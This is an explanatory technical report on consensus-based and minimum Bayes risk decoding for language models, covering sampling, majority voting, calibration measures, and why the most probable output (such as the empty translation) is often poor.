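# Consensus-based decoding as a route to more truthful and better-calibrated answers

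## What is consensus-based decoding, and what is it supposed to deliver?

Consensus-based decoding is a family of methods that put the same question to a language model repeatedly and return the output that agrees best with the rest. People hope these methods will give answers that are true more often, along with a number for judging how far to trust each one. Whether either hope is reasonable depends on how a language model produces text.

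### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

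Here x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. Longer texts have very small probabilities because there are so many possible texts. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) estimates that there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible hundred-token texts.

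The model produces only probabilities, so a separate procedure, called the decoding rule, has to turn them into the single text that a user sees.

Greedy decoding simply takes the most probable token at every step, without considering what follows. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.30, although the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search partly fixes this by keeping and extending a few high-scoring partial outputs at each step. If it kept two, it would find the 0.36 text. Beam search is an approximate search for the mode, the output the model gives the highest probability. The mode is often disappointing, and according to Aboulalaâ, beam search has disappeared from conversational systems.

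Those systems sample instead. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at random at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability. The token whose piece is hit joins the context, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats. One complete output drawn this way is a sample. The probability of a text is the product of its step probabilities, so drawing token by token produces each whole text with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. Consensus methods rely on this fact when they use the share of samples in which something appears to estimate the model's probability for it.

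Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing a token, most commonly with temperature, written T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 change to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set T = 1 by default in their programming interfaces, according to Aboulalaâ, while DeepSeek documents T = 0.6 for its web interface. Several frontier models now work only at the default setting.

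When the sampling temperature is near 0, the samples are nearly identical, so they agree regardless of what the model has learned. A measure of agreement therefore means little unless the reader knows the temperature used.

### One question, ten samples

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have one indisputable answer. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

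Out of ten samples for this question, six might name Sugeno, three John Hopfield and one Teuvo Kohonen. A user who takes a single sample then has a four-in-ten chance of getting a wrong name. A program that picks the most frequent name among all ten returns Sugeno, with a vote share of 0.6, the fraction of samples that gave that name.

The program has to count answers and ignore wording. "Michio Sugeno" and "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno" are different texts with different probabilities, but they give the same answer. The answer distribution assigns each answer the total probability of all the texts that lead to it. The vote share estimates the largest probability in this distribution. With ten samples, the estimate is rough. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a hundred samples.

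Votes are easy to count when answers are short. For translations or paragraphs, where no two samples match exactly, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding scores how similar the outputs are instead of counting matches. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that voting over short answers is a special case of MBR decoding. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" results reported for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as MBR decoding with exact match.

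Real samples can be much worse than those in the Sugeno example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten independent trials the model always answered "2" or "3", although the correct answer is 1.

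Voting could not have produced a correct answer to either question, because no sample was right. But the scatter in the birthday samples at least signals a problem, while a vote over the letter counts would have returned a wrong number with a vote share of at least one half. The difference probably comes from the number of plausible wrong answers. A guessed birthday can land on any of 364 wrong dates, so two guesses rarely match, whereas there are only a few plausible ways to miscount a letter in a short word.

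### Selection and confidence

Consensus-based decoding is supposed to deliver an answer that is true more often than a single sample, and the degree of agreement should indicate how likely that answer is to be right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) appealed to both benefits in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, which made voting popular for reasoning problems. Their method samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. They compared it to the way people become more confident of an answer when they reach it by several different routes.

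Voting can offer more accurate answers and a measure of how reliable they are, and either benefit can occur without the other, though discussions tend to treat them as one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples on every question and scatters the rest over many wrong answers. With enough samples the vote is always right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the vote share stays at 0.6 and greatly understates how reliable the vote is. Suppose instead that a model always answers half the questions correctly and scatters its samples over wrong answers on the other half. Voting leaves accuracy at 50%, but the vote share is low on exactly the questions the model gets wrong, so it identifies every error. Evidence that voting improves answers is therefore not evidence that it helps a team decide when to call in a human.

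### Accuracy, truthfulness, consistency and calibration

Truthfulness differs from accuracy, which is the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. The paper therefore scores informativeness separately.

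A model can answer more questions correctly than another and still give many more false answers. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 5.1% correctly, but it also answered only 19.6% incorrectly because it mostly declined to answer. A voting rule that must always return an answer can improve accuracy, but getting a model to decline requires a confidence score and a threshold.

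Truthfulness is also distinct from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests honesty by comparing a model's statement with the belief it expresses under neutral questioning. A sincere mistake passes that test, but consensus methods are meant to reduce such mistakes.

Consistency means that a model's samples agree with one another. It depends only on the samples, so one can measure it to any precision without knowing any of the right answers.

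Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them. This lack of published results is part of the appeal of vote share, which anyone who can query a model several times can compute and check.

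Wei and colleagues asked several models each SimpleQA question 100 times at T = 1, took the most frequent answer, and compared its frequency with how often it was correct. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview accuracy roughly matched frequency. So, at least for those models, agreement among a model's answers to a short factual question was evidence that the most frequent one was correct.

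### Two ways to score a confidence score

Researchers mostly report two numbers for a confidence score, and the numbers answer different questions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for larger groups. Zero is ideal. The result depends somewhat on how the answers are grouped.

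AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

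Four answers are enough to show how the two measures differ. Score A could be an answer's vote share across ten samples. Score B is the overall accuracy for every answer.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **ECE** | | 0.45 | 0 |

Score A ranks the answers perfectly but is badly calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 for half of the answers and 0.9 for the other half, which have a confidence of 0.9 but are never right, so the average gap is 0.45. Score B has a perfect ECE but is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A score that ranks well can be far more distorted than Score A. In an example from *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025), AUROC stays at 1 even though a correct answer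 gets a confidence below one in a billion.

Score A's defect is easier to fix than Score B's. Someone with a stock of questions whose answers are known can measure how often answers at each level of Score A are correct, then relabel the levels to match. Relabelling can't make Score B distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same value. This is one reason to look at AUROC first when judging vote share. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC partly because a vote share can take only a few values when samples are few. With two samples, it is either 0.5 or 1. But a user who reads "90% agreement" as "90% likely to be true" is relying on calibration, which AUROC does not measure.

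### From what a model outputs to what is true

Voting measures what a model tends to output. Taking more samples makes the estimate of its answer distribution more precise, and in the limit the vote is certain to return the model's most probable answer, but no step checks that answer against external facts.

Training doesn't close the gap either. It rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that came next in its training data, which pushes the probabilities towards calibration. But as Aboulalaâ stresses, these are probabilities that a certain token comes next, and a model can be perfectly calibrated about that while giving high probability to a false statement that people often write. Lin and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods. When they asked the largest GPT-3 model they tested what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad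 luck. Later training stages, which tune a model towards responses that people prefer, concentrate its probabilities further without a matching gain in accuracy, so its samples are likely to agree more than they should.

Consensus therefore needs an extra assumption. If it is used to select an answer, the true answer must be the model's single most probable one, even if its probability is well below one half. If it is used to measure confidence, the questions on which the model's samples agree must mostly be the ones it gets right. Wang and colleagues proposed a hypothesis of this kind, that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where there are many possible mistakes and they lead to different numbers. But it is a claim about how models err, and only a comparison with known answers can test it.

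On a yes-or-no question, majority voting improves accuracy only if the model gives the right answer in more than half of its samples. If it is right in 60% of samples, a vote of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If it is right in 40%, the same votes are right about 25% and 2% of the time, because extra samples make the vote more likely to match the answer the model already favors.

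The average of many people's guesses often beats the individual guesses, a finding known as the wisdom of crowds. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, treat repeated samples from one model as an "inner crowd" and point out that a crowd's errors must be at most weakly correlated for this to work. The samples are drawn independently, but they all come from the same model with the same training data, so they can still go wrong in the same way. When they do, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue, no rule that uses only the model's own signals can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

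Disagreement among samples is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of correctness. If a question has exactly one right answer and the most frequent answer among ten samples appears only three times, at least seven of the samples are wrong, whatever the model's training was like. Ten identical samples, however, could all be right or all be wrong. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the Denisov-Blanch study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, similarly concludes that agreement among AI systems should not count as proof but may still help show which questions need to be checked by a search, a tool or a human.

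## Why is the most probable output often a poor one?

The obvious alternative to consensus is to return the mode, the most probable output. Classifiers do this: a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs returns whichever label has the higher probability. For years, machine translation systems were built to do the same. They were trained on millions of sentence pairs to give human translations high probability, then used beam search to look for the most probable translation of each new sentence. But beam search is approximate, and when researchers found the true modes, more than half of them were blank.

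### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation under a neural machine translation (NMT) system. The search cannot check every translation, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more twenty-token translations than there are atoms in the observable universe. But a partial translation can only lose probability as it grows, since each added token multiplies its probability by a number below one. The search starts with the probability of a translation found by beam search, then explores the alternatives branch by branch. It can therefore abandon a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far.

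For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, a standard English-German model assigned the highest probability to the empty translation, which contains no words.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search is meant to find a model's most probable translation, but it produced decent translations largely because it failed to do so. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these translation systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory. In the standard model, the most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Other model designs had the same problem to varying degrees, with the most probable translation empty for between 25.8% and 47.7%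 of sentences.

### Length bias and the beam search curse

An empty translation can be the mode and still be very improbable. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), whose title refers to "maximum a posteriori" decoding, or returning the mode, gives the example of a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. A Chinese-English model gave the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" about 1 in 15,000. The model put more than 99.9% of its probability on non-empty translations, but this was divided among so many possible wordings that none was as probable as the empty one.

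This gets worse as sentences get longer. If the tokens of a twenty-token translation have an average probability of about 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. A one in 100,000 chance of stopping immediately is then enough to make the blank output the mode. To prevent this, the blank's probability would have to shrink exponentially with sentence length, as fast as that of the full translations. When Yoshida and colleagues measured it in the Chinese-English model, it fell only moderately for longer sentences. The resulting tendency towards short outputs is known as length bias.

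Banning the empty translation barely helps. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still far too short. Length normalisation, a common remedy, divides the log probability by the length. This brought the lengths back to normal, but on the sentences where they could run exact search, it still scored only 36.4 BLEU, against 37.0 for plain beam search of width 10.

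Length bias also explains the "beam search curse", which had puzzled translation researchers because widening the search past a certain point makes translations worse. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) reports that BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped dramatically. A narrow beam avoids empty translations by accident. At the first step, the empty translation is ranked against one-word beginnings such as "The", whose probabilities don't yet account for the rest of the sentence. If ten beginnings rank above it, a beam of ten discards it permanently, but a beam of several hundred may keep it. Once the probabilities of the full translations have fallen to one in a million, the empty one ranks first. The same thing happens with translations that end a few words early.

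### A thousand samples per sentence

All of this evidence concerns the single most probable output. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that one output is a poor basis for judging a whole distribution, and looked at random samples instead. They trained models to translate German, Sinhala and Nepali to and from English, using about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and very few for the other two languages. For each source sentence, they drew 1,000 samples without adjusting the model's probabilities, then added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. They did this for sentences held out from the training data and for separate test sets, which for Sinhala and Nepali came from a different kind of text.

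| | Held-out sentences, all languages | Test set, German | Test sets, Sinhala and Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets, a thousand samples covered less than 1% of the probability and almost never included the translation that beam search would have returned. The empty translation was also rare. It appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of the held-out sentences and 2.8% to 33.3% of the test sentences, and in those cases it appeared about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples.

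The most probable outcome can be very unrepresentative. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Yet that sequence has a probability below one in 10²², and a typical sequence has about 60 heads. Eikema and Aziz similarly call the mode of a translation model, its most probable output, "essentially arbitrary".

Eikema and Aziz also compared the samples with human translations of the held-out sentences on length, word frequency and word order. The samples matched the human lengths reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short. Beam search agreed least with the training data on nearly all the word statistics. They inferred that the models had learned a good deal about translation, and that the decoding rule was at least partly responsible for the failures that others had blamed on the models or their training.

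Returning a random sample instead also works poorly. On English-to-German news, a single sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference, against 34.9 for beam search. Using the reference to pick the best of 30 samples raised the score to 35.7, so the samples included good translations. Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk decoding as a way to find them without a reference, and in their tests it was often on a par with beam search.

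### How far is the decoding rule to blame?

The inference is only partly right. A model could match human text on average length and word frequency while mistranslating every sentence. The 14-point gap between a random sample and beam search also means that the model gives much of its probability to mediocre translations. The comparison with human text covered only sentences like those in the training data, whereas the probability was spread most thinly on other kinds of text. Model quality also matters. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger, highly optimised model had half as many empty modes as the standard one. And returning a blank translation for one sentence in a thousand is still a mistake, though a rare one. The model itself seems to make a small error, and searching for the mode makes that error the output for half of the sentences.

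Stahlberg and colleagues came close to a controlled test by training the same type of model on translation and on correcting grammatical errors. A sentence has many good translations but only a few good corrections, which they confirmed by measuring how much the versions written by different people varied. The problems vanished in grammar correction, where performance levelled off at a beam of 10 and didn't fall with wider beams. Beam search found the mode every time once the beam was wider than 10, whereas in translation even a beam of 500 missed it for more than 20% of sentences. The grammar model gave its single best output about 40% of the probability on average. Even within translation, the model's top 100 outputs covered less probability for sentences that people translated in more varied ways. So the trouble depends on how many good outputs have to share the probability, and neither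 the model design nor the search for the mode is enough to cause it.

Yoshida and colleagues go further and argue that even a perfect model can have a terrible mode, because the training data contain mistakes. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples have been replaced by one of 10 bad outputs, such as a blank or a copy of the source. A perfectly trained model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the mode is bad only if ε is above one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, a bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Even if only one training example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be bad, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

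They also describe noise that has the opposite effect. If each word in an otherwise perfect 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled, a model that learned this distribution would produce samples with ten mistakes on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Mode-seeking can therefore avoid common errors that all look different, which sampling reproduces, but it is vulnerable to rare errors that always look the same.

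If a few repetitive bad outputs are hiding good ones, excluding the bad ones should uncover a good mode. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the most probable translation of a given exact length. These translations were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length was sufficient, although the search required so much computation that it was limited to 12 tokens. The Stahlberg and Byrne results fit with this better than they first appear to, because a minimum length still lets the bias toward short outputs push the translation down to the shortest permitted length, which an exact length prevents. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU and beat beam search. For longer sentences, Yoshida and colleagues used an approximate search guided by a classifier that predicts the remaining length. Its translations were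 more probable than those of a beam search forced to the same length, and they also scored higher on a learned quality metric.

The remedy requires knowing which defects to exclude. The translation experiments took the right length from the human reference, which a real system doesn't have. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, disputes the explanation itself. He accepts that noisy data can cause bad modes but points to an earlier experiment in which models gave blanks more probability than the references even though the training data contained no blanks. He also objects that the argument is based on data with many outputs for each input, whereas real training data usually contain one.

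His own hypothesis is that bad modes are a side effect of generalisation. The exact text a model must continue is almost never in its training data, so the model generalises from contexts that it encodes in a similar way. For "He repaired the old", it might draw on "He painted the old" and "She looked at the colorful", and give some probability to "sky". Over a long output, these small errors add up and spread the probability thinly, so a blank or a copy can become the most probable output. This is a position paper without experiments, so the idea remains untested. Still, under all three accounts, the mode should be worst where there are many acceptable outputs.

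### Models tuned to follow instructions

Translation systems from 2019 are very different from today's tuned assistants. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the mode, or most probable output, for 1,000 instructions. They tested LLaMA-7B, which is untuned, and two versions of it tuned on instructions or conversations, Alpaca and Guanaco. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. But tuning also brought new oddities. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the instruction. Otherwise, according to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the tuned models' non-empty modes were usually good. These models are small by current standards, so they give only indirect evidence about the leading systems.

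Tuning concentrates probability, which is one reason to expect better modes. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured a "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. A twenty-token output has about a million plausible versions at a branching factor of 2, but about 38 at 1.2. With so few alternatives, the choice of decoding rule matters less, as Yang and colleagues observed. But even a factor of 1.2 leaves about 10³⁹ versions of a 500-token answer, so the most probable long answer can still have a negligible share of the probability.

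Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more often correct, which is the more important question for this report. They used eight decoding methods, open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction following. Within a benchmark, more probable outputs were usually correct more often, especially in tuned models. But when they changed a method's settings to get more probable outputs, accuracy was about as likely to fall as to rise. Probability was also a weak guide to which of several responses to the same question were right.

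These results are compatible. Across a benchmark, an answer's probability probably tracks the question's difficulty, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both confident and correct. That could make probability useful as a confidence score. But when choosing between two answers to the same question, one may be more probable only because it is written in a more common way.

*A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) is more pessimistic, using a formal derivation and experiments on open models to argue that models tuned on human preferences have a trade-off between an output's probability and its quality. But "quality" in this line of work often means the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict what people like, so the result doesn't directly concern truth.

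The beam search curse has a modern counterpart. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search over whole reasoning steps on 5,975 questions, keeping the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability per token. With a beam of 4, the search extends each of four partial solutions in four ways and keeps the best four of the 16 results. Compared with no search, this did not change accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9 points for Mistral-7B.

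Length bias is an unlikely culprit here, because the score is an average per token. Dalal and colleagues blame selection among noisy scores. The highest of many noisy scores usually owes part of its rank to luck, and the more wrong candidates there are, the luckier the luckiest one will be. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best of n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck alone. Search should help only while the correct candidate's real advantage, Δ, is larger than that, which limits the useful number of candidates to about

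n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is between two and three candidates if the advantage equals the noise, and about 91 if the advantage is three times the noise. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps replaced the model's own probability, the same search at the same width improved accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, so the problem was using probability to measure correctness, not the search.

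### From strings to answers

In question answering, there is a further reason why the most probable output can be wrong: the different phrasings of an answer split its probability. In the Rosenblatt Award example, suppose the model's probabilities matched the ten samples and were divided among phrasings like this:

| Output | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "John Hopfield" | 0.28 | Hopfield |
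| "Michio Sugeno" | 0.25 | Sugeno |
| "Sugeno" | 0.20 | Sugeno |
| "The 2010 award went to Michio Sugeno" | 0.15 | Sugeno |
| "Teuvo Kohonen" | 0.10 | Kohonen |
| "It was Hopfield" | 0.02 | Hopfield |

The most probable output is "John Hopfield", which is wrong. The model gives the right answer, Sugeno, twice as much probability in total, but splits it across several outputs, so a rule that counts answers would return Sugeno.

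Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where researchers often had a model pick the most probable option. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada". If the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, GPT-3 ranks "Canada" higher, because it has put most of its probability for the right country on more common names. Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt, to correct for how rare its wording is. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

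Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this effect is limited, because competing phrasings can only take probability that isn't on the listed options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. In general, split phrasings can't change the result if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options along with two worked examples, split phrasings could have affected at most 5% of the predictions. But listing the options made some models without instruction tuning less accurate.

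How far the findings from translation apply to a question therefore depends on how many ways there are to answer it. A yes or no, a number or the letter of an option has few phrasings, so the most probable string usually gives the most probable answer, much as in grammar correction. The exact searches by Yoshida and colleagues fit this pattern. When plain LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, the instruction was mostly a request for a fact with a single answer, while the tuned models' empty modes came mostly from open-ended questions. A paragraph of explanation can be phrased in many ways, so it is closer to translation. If a model reasons at length before it answers, even a one-word answer comes at the end of a long text, so the total probability of each answer has to include every line of reasoning that leads to it.

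## How does minimum Bayes risk decoding choose an output?

MBR decoding returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have written, so it doesn't need to group outputs by answer. Adding up the probability of every phrasing of an answer works only if a program can tell which outputs give the same answer. Translations and summaries rarely fall into such groups, because two of them usually overlap in part.

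### Maximising expected utility

The rule comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The best choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a dry walk without an umbrella has a utility of 1, getting soaked has a utility of 0, and carrying an umbrella has a utility of 0.8 in any weather. Dry weather is more likely, but leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of only 0.7, so taking it is better.

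In decoding, the uncertain fact is which output would have been ideal. A utility function u(h, y) gives the value of returning h if the ideal output is y. Since nobody knows y, MBR decoding averages over every output the model could produce, weighted by its probability:

U(h) = Σ p(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over all outputs y

It then returns the h with the highest U(h). The name comes from an equivalent version that minimizes expected loss, called the "Bayes risk", instead of maximizing expected utility.

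Suppose a model gives the empty string a probability of 0.04 and each of 32 paraphrases of a good translation a probability of 0.03. The utility is 1 between identical outputs, 0.7 between two different paraphrases, and 0 between a paraphrase and the empty string. The expected utility of each paraphrase is then

0.03 × 1 + 31 × 0.03 × 0.7 + 0.04 × 0 ≈ 0.68

| Output | Probability | Expected utility with exact match | Expected utility with partial credit |
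|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Each of the 32 paraphrases | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

With exact match as the utility, an output's expected utility is its probability, so MBR decoding returns the mode, here the empty string. With partial credit for similar outputs, any of the paraphrases has a much higher expected utility than the empty string. The credit doesn't have to be accurate, because a paraphrase scores higher as long as the utility between two different paraphrases is above about 0.011.

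Bertsch and colleagues describe MBR decoding as a search for the mode over features of the text, such as which words it contains, rather than over exact strings. In the example, the empty string is the most probable single output, but the paraphrases form the group of similar outputs with the highest total probability.

### From speech recognition to translation

Speech recognition researchers had a practical reason to abandon the most probable output. Returning the most probable word string minimises the chance of getting the sentence wrong, but recognisers are normally judged by word error rate (Xu, Povey and colleagues, 2010). Suppose a recogniser gives "new speech" a probability of 0.40, "nice beach" 0.35 and "nice peach" 0.25. "New speech" is the most likely to be entirely right, but both its words are wrong if either alternative is correct, so it has 1.2 expected errors. "Nice beach"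 has 1.05 because it shares a word with "nice peach".

Goel and Byrne (1999), in *Task dependent loss functions in speech recognition*, chose the transcript with the lowest expected loss under the task's measure. The exact calculation required too much computation, so earlier systems only reordered a short list of the most probable transcripts. Goel and Byrne instead searched a lattice, a compact graph that holds many more transcripts, and reduced word errors on telephone conversations by a modest but significant amount.

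*Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied techniques from *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition* (Goel and Byrne, 2000) to Chinese-English translation. Kumar and Byrne called the result a "consensus translation", the one closest on average to all the likely translations. They reordered the 1,000 most probable translations of each sentence using BLEU, which measures the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. This raised the BLEU score only from 31.2 to 31.5, a gain about the size of the margin of error. The choice of utility determines what improves. When they used a utility based on grammatical structure, the grammatical measure improved but BLEU fell to 30.7.

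Ideally, the average would be taken over the true distribution of human-quality translations. Nobody has that distribution, so Kumar and Byrne used the translation model's probabilities instead, and said so explicitly. Later versions of the method make the same substitution.

Jinnai (2026) reports in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* that speech recognition still mostly uses beam search, even though MBR decoding with samples has outperformed beam search in many text tasks.

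### Estimating expected utility from samples

No program can sum over all possible outputs or consider all of them as candidates. The version that Eikema and Aziz proposed in 2020 uses samples for both purposes:

1. Draw S samples, y₁ to y_S, from the model without adjusting its probabilities.
2. Give each sample h the score [u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, y_S)] / S, its average utility when compared with all S samples.
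3. Return the sample with the highest score.

This takes S² comparisons, or 900 for 30 samples. The average in step 2 is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random draws.

In the paraphrase example, ten samples might contain one empty string and nine different paraphrases. Each paraphrase then scores (1 + 8 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.66 and the empty string scores 0.1, so ten samples are plenty to separate them. Finding the mode by counting would take far more samples. The empty string is only 0.01 more probable than any given paraphrase, and a difference that small reaches twice its standard error at about 2,800 samples. Scoring by similarity takes fewer because every sample provides evidence about every candidate, including candidates that appear only once.

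In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) raised the number of samples, S, from 30 to 405 and found that translation scores improved steadily for every language pair. They concluded that this method has no equivalent of the beam search curse.

### Four design choices

The basic algorithm uses each sample both as a candidate for the final output and as evidence of what the ideal output might look like. Bertsch and colleagues separate these roles and describe every MBR method by four choices: the candidates, the evidence samples, the utility function, and the probability distribution that the evidence should represent.

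They also show that MBR decoding works like range voting, an election in which every voter scores every candidate and the candidate with the highest average score wins. The evidence samples are the voters, so they need to be representative, whereas the candidate outputs only need to be good.

If the evidence is unrepresentative, every candidate's score can be wrong. Eikema and Aziz tested this by comparing estimates from different kinds of evidence with accurate estimates based on 1,000 unadjusted samples. Beam search outputs gave biased estimates, and so did nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens at each step. Smaller sets of unadjusted samples gave noisy but unbiased estimates.

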